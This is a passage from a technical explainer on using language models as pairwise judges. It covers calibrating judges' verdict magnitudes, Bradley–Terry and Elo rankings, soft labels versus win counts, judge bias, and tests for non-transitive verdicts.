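|---|---|
| Gap between the two highest grades | 0.01 |
| Spread of five repeated grades | 0.26 |
| Width of the judge's stated 95% interval | 0.26 |

The gap did so badly partly because the two highest grades were tied for 99 percent of prompts. A signed score from direct comparison produces far fewer ties, so this result doesn't show that its magnitude would fail as well. But Landesberg also found a problem that could affect any magnitude. When the gap was larger, the judge was wrong slightly less often, but its mistakes tended to be worse, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

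The stated interval was better because wider intervals came with more frequent and more serious errors. The 95 percent intervals contained the reference score only 74 percent of the time, but ranking the prompts by interval width was still useful. The correlation was weaker on mathematics problems, at 0.13, and in a follow-up on 300 prompts, at 0.10.

Even 0.26 is a modest correlation. When the budget covered reviewing a quarter of the prompts, choosing them at random gave an average quality of 0.798, choosing by the gap gave 0.800, and choosing by interval width gave 0.808. A perfect choice would have given 0.836, so interval width achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement over random choice.

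If you need to promise a certain error rate, a cut-off on the magnitude is the right tool. If you want review to do the most good, you also need to estimate how much harm a wrong verdict would do. For example, you might send all medical prompts to human reviewers, whatever the magnitude. In either case, reviewing a small random sample of the accepted verdicts is worthwhile because it will show whether new pairs have stopped resembling the labelled ones.

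### The Bradley–Terry model and the Elo scale

Rankings combine many verdicts, so errors on single pairs matter less if they don't consistently favour one model. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. The code that Arena has released for its leaderboards uses it too. It gives every competitor a strength θ and sets

probability that X beats Y = σ(θX − θY),

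where σ is the logistic function. If X beats Y 70 percent of the time, X is ahead by ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85. If Y beats Z 60 percent of the time, Y is ahead by 0.41. X should then be 1.25 ahead of Z and beat it 78 percent of the time. With many models and uneven data, a program finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely.

Leaderboards usually show strengths on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

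Elo = 1500 + (400 / ln 10) × θ.

Only differences matter. A lead of 100 points means a 64 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91 percent.

For each pair, the fitting program needs a label y between 0 and 1, and it maximises the sum of

y × ln(probability that A wins) + (1 − y) × ln(probability that B wins).

If you use only the signs, y is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. To use the magnitudes too, you can count a strong win several times, or use a soft label, which sets y to the calibrated probability from the previous section, σ(βs).

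### Ten verdicts and two winners

These methods can disagree about which of two systems is better. Suppose a judge compares systems X and Y on ten prompts using a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores favor X. It returns +1 seven times and −3 three times.

| Method | Result for X | System ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Count signs | 7 wins of 10, 70% | X |
| Count scores of ±2 and ±3 as three wins | 7 wins of 16, 44% | Y |
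| Soft labels, β = 0.45 | 49% | Y, barely |
| Soft labels, β = 1 | 53% | X |
| Mean signed score | −0.2 | Y |

X wins most of the pairs and has the lower mean. (Ten verdicts are too few to settle which system is better, but the same pattern over 1,000 prompts would leave the same disagreement.)

The soft labels, with a β fitted to your own users, estimate how often those users would choose X. The mean signed score is more useful if three bad failures would do more harm than seven small improvements would do good. This average makes sense only if the magnitude measures the quality gap and a step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as a step from 2 to 3.

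Giving strong wins extra weight is a compromise, and it is the purpose of Arena-Hard's five labels. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the post that launched the benchmark, reports that the extra weight helped to separate models. But the size of the weight is a choice, and in the example any weight above 7/3 puts Y ahead. A strong win counted three times is still one verdict, so a program that treats it as three independent verdicts will produce error margins that are too narrow. Resampling whole prompts is a safer way to estimate the margins.

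The effect of the weight also depends on how readily a judge declares a strong win. LMSYS found that Claude 3 Opus tended not to call a response significantly better, even when it had identified an error, while GPT-4-Turbo penalised such errors heavily. Partly for this reason, Yi-34B scored 23 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 47 with Claude. Newer leaderboards are also sensitive to the choice of judge. Kargi and Salinas note that changing the judge on Arena-Hard moved Gemini 2.5 from second place, with a win rate of 79 percent, to eighth, with 49 percent.

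### Why signs exaggerate the distance between models

The strongest evidence for soft labels comes from Kargi and Salinas, who used the eight judges and fitted β values described in the previous section. They estimated each of 55 models' Elo ratings from the judge's verdicts and compared it with the rating from human votes. When fitting β, they left out the human votes for the model being rated.

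Soft labels reduced the average error across the judges from 45.9 Elo points, with signs alone, to 17.9. For an even match, an error of 45.9 points gives a predicted win rate of 57 percent, while 17.9 points gives 53 percent. Every judge improved, from DeepSeek-V3.2 (63.4 to 17.1) to Qwen3-32B (27.5 to 16.7). The order of the models hardly changed, and the rank correlation with the human leaderboard moved by no more than 0.012 for any judge.

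Scores based only on signs overrated strong models and underrated weak ones. Suppose a judge slightly prefers a model (+1) on 80 percent of prompts and slightly prefers its opponent (−1) on the rest, and people agree with the judge on 61 percent of such close pairs. Counting only signs, the model wins 80 percent of the time, a lead of 241 Elo points. People would choose it only 57 percent of the time, a lead of 46 points. The judge has identified the better model, but counting each slight preference as a full win makes the lead look about five times as large as it is.

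Gera, Boni and colleagues (*JuStRank*, 2024) found the same exaggeration when they used 48 judges to rank 63 systems. Where people preferred one system about 80 percent of the time, Llama-3.1-405B's verdicts often favored it more than 90 percent of the time. The judges that exaggerated most also tended to rank the systems better (a correlation of 0.55). Signs are therefore often sufficient for ranking models, but not for measuring the gap between them.

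Soft labels can't correct a judge's bias for or against a particular model. Most of Gera and colleagues' judges overrated Athene-70B and underrated an older GPT-4, which was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Judges that did better on single verdicts weren't always better at ranking systems, because a few errors that all favour one system can distort a ranking more than many scattered ones.

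Kargi and Salinas also put an interval around each new model's rating, based on how far the judge's ratings of other models had been from the human ones. Depending on the judge, the median width of a 90 percent interval was 74 to 143 points with soft labels and 132 to 261 points with signs. Even a 74-point interval is too wide to separate two models that are 30 points apart.

When several judges contribute to one ranking, their verdicts shouldn't all count equally. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the difference in strength between two models by a separate sensitivity for each judge. A judge with a sensitivity near zero is close to guessing and hardly affects the ranking. In the paper's simulations, the 95 percent intervals from the ordinary ranking model, which treats all judges alike, missed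 the true strengths more often as the data grew, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate. The judge-aware method needs no human labels, but without them it can't detect a bias that all the judges share.

### When to keep only the signs

Sood argues in *From Scores to Signs* (March 2026) that a judge can be good at comparing responses and bad at measuring them. A win rate of 65 percent means the same thing whatever scale the judge uses. If an update leads a judge to return +2 where it used to return +1, the signs don't change, but a soft label based on the old β of 0.45 would rise from 61 to 71 percent even though the responses were the same.

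A magnitude can contain little information. In Sood's data, GPT-4.1-nano graded 480 responses from 0 to 1 and gave 61 percent of them a grade of exactly 0.85. Sood then paired the responses and used GPT-5's grades as the reference. When GPT-4.1-nano's grades for a pair differed, the sign of the difference matched the reference 73.6 percent of the time.

That figure is weak evidence about ordinary comparisons, because nearly all these pairs combine answers to different prompts. Sood also compared 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge gave different grades in 26 of them and was right in 22 of those, or 85 percent. It was right in all 18 that included a deliberately unhelpful answer, but in only four of the other eight, which is what guessing would achieve. The data support the complaint about magnitudes better than the claim that signs are reliable.

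Sood's method still uses magnitudes. It learns from a small labelled set how often each difference in grades leads to a win, then averages the resulting probabilities, much as soft labels do. Sood therefore disagrees little with Kargi and Salinas, since both sides advise against using raw magnitudes as units of quality. If people agree with your judge more often as the magnitude rises, and β stays about the same when you refit it on new data, soft labels are the better choice. If agreement is flat or β keeps changing, it is better to use only the signs and not interpret the distances between models.

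### Do the magnitudes add up?

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that differences in strength add up, as the leads of 0.85 and 0.41 did in the example above. You can check this without human labels by having the judge compare three systems, A, B and C, in all three pairs.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025; a different Xu from the one who modelled judges' sensitivities) ran this test in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. GPT-4-Turbo's own responses won 50 percent of the time against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's won 68 percent of the time against Claude 3 Opus's. The log-odds of these win rates are 0 and 0.75, which sum to 0.75, so GPT-4-Turbo should also beat Claude 3 Opus 68 percent of the time. It won 72 percent of the time, a difference of 33 Elo points.

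A mismatch between average win rates doesn't prove that the judge is inconsistent. Suppose A is ahead of B by 2 on half the prompts and behind by 2 on the rest, while B is always ahead of C by 0.75. On every prompt, the margin between A and C is the sum of the other two margins. A and B each win half their matches, and B beats C 68 percent of the time, yet A beats C only 58 percent of the time. It is better to run the test prompt by prompt.

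On a scale that ends at +3, two scores of +2 can't add up to +4, so a test of whether scores add up needs pairs close enough for the total to stay within the scale. If each answer instead gets one fixed grade on its own, the differences always add up, because (9 − 6) + (6 − 3) = 9 − 3 whatever the grades mean, so passing the test is informative only if the judge compares each pair afresh.

The signs can fail more obviously when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a cycle that no ranking can reproduce. Xu and colleagues looked for cycles on single prompts in four sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo produced them on 4 to 8 percent of prompts, most often when the three models were similar, and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21 to 23 percent. Verdicts chosen by coin toss would form a cycle 25 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely better than chance on this test. Both judges are old, and current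 ones may do much better.

Position bias caused some of the cycles. Averaging the verdicts from both orders, instead of assigning the order at random, reduced GPT-4-Turbo's cycles by 17 to 44 percent. But some cycles remained on prompts where swapping the order never changed the winner, so the judge was probably using different standards for different pairs. Among changes to the judge's prompt, adding a checklist reduced the cycles slightly, while asking for step-by-step reasoning and allowing ties made them more common.

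The cycles on single prompts mostly cancelled out in the averages, and no three of the 20 models formed a cycle overall. But when Xu and colleagues used each model in turn as the fixed baseline, only 20 percent of the models kept the same rank throughout. Comparing every pair of models and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.950 to 0.964, with length control in both cases.

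Comparing 20 models with one another takes 190 pairings. Xu and colleagues use fewer by choosing each new opponent to be close to the model's current estimated strength. A model joining a leaderboard of 20 then needs about five opponents instead of 19, and the resulting rankings matched the human one almost as well as rankings from all the pairings did.
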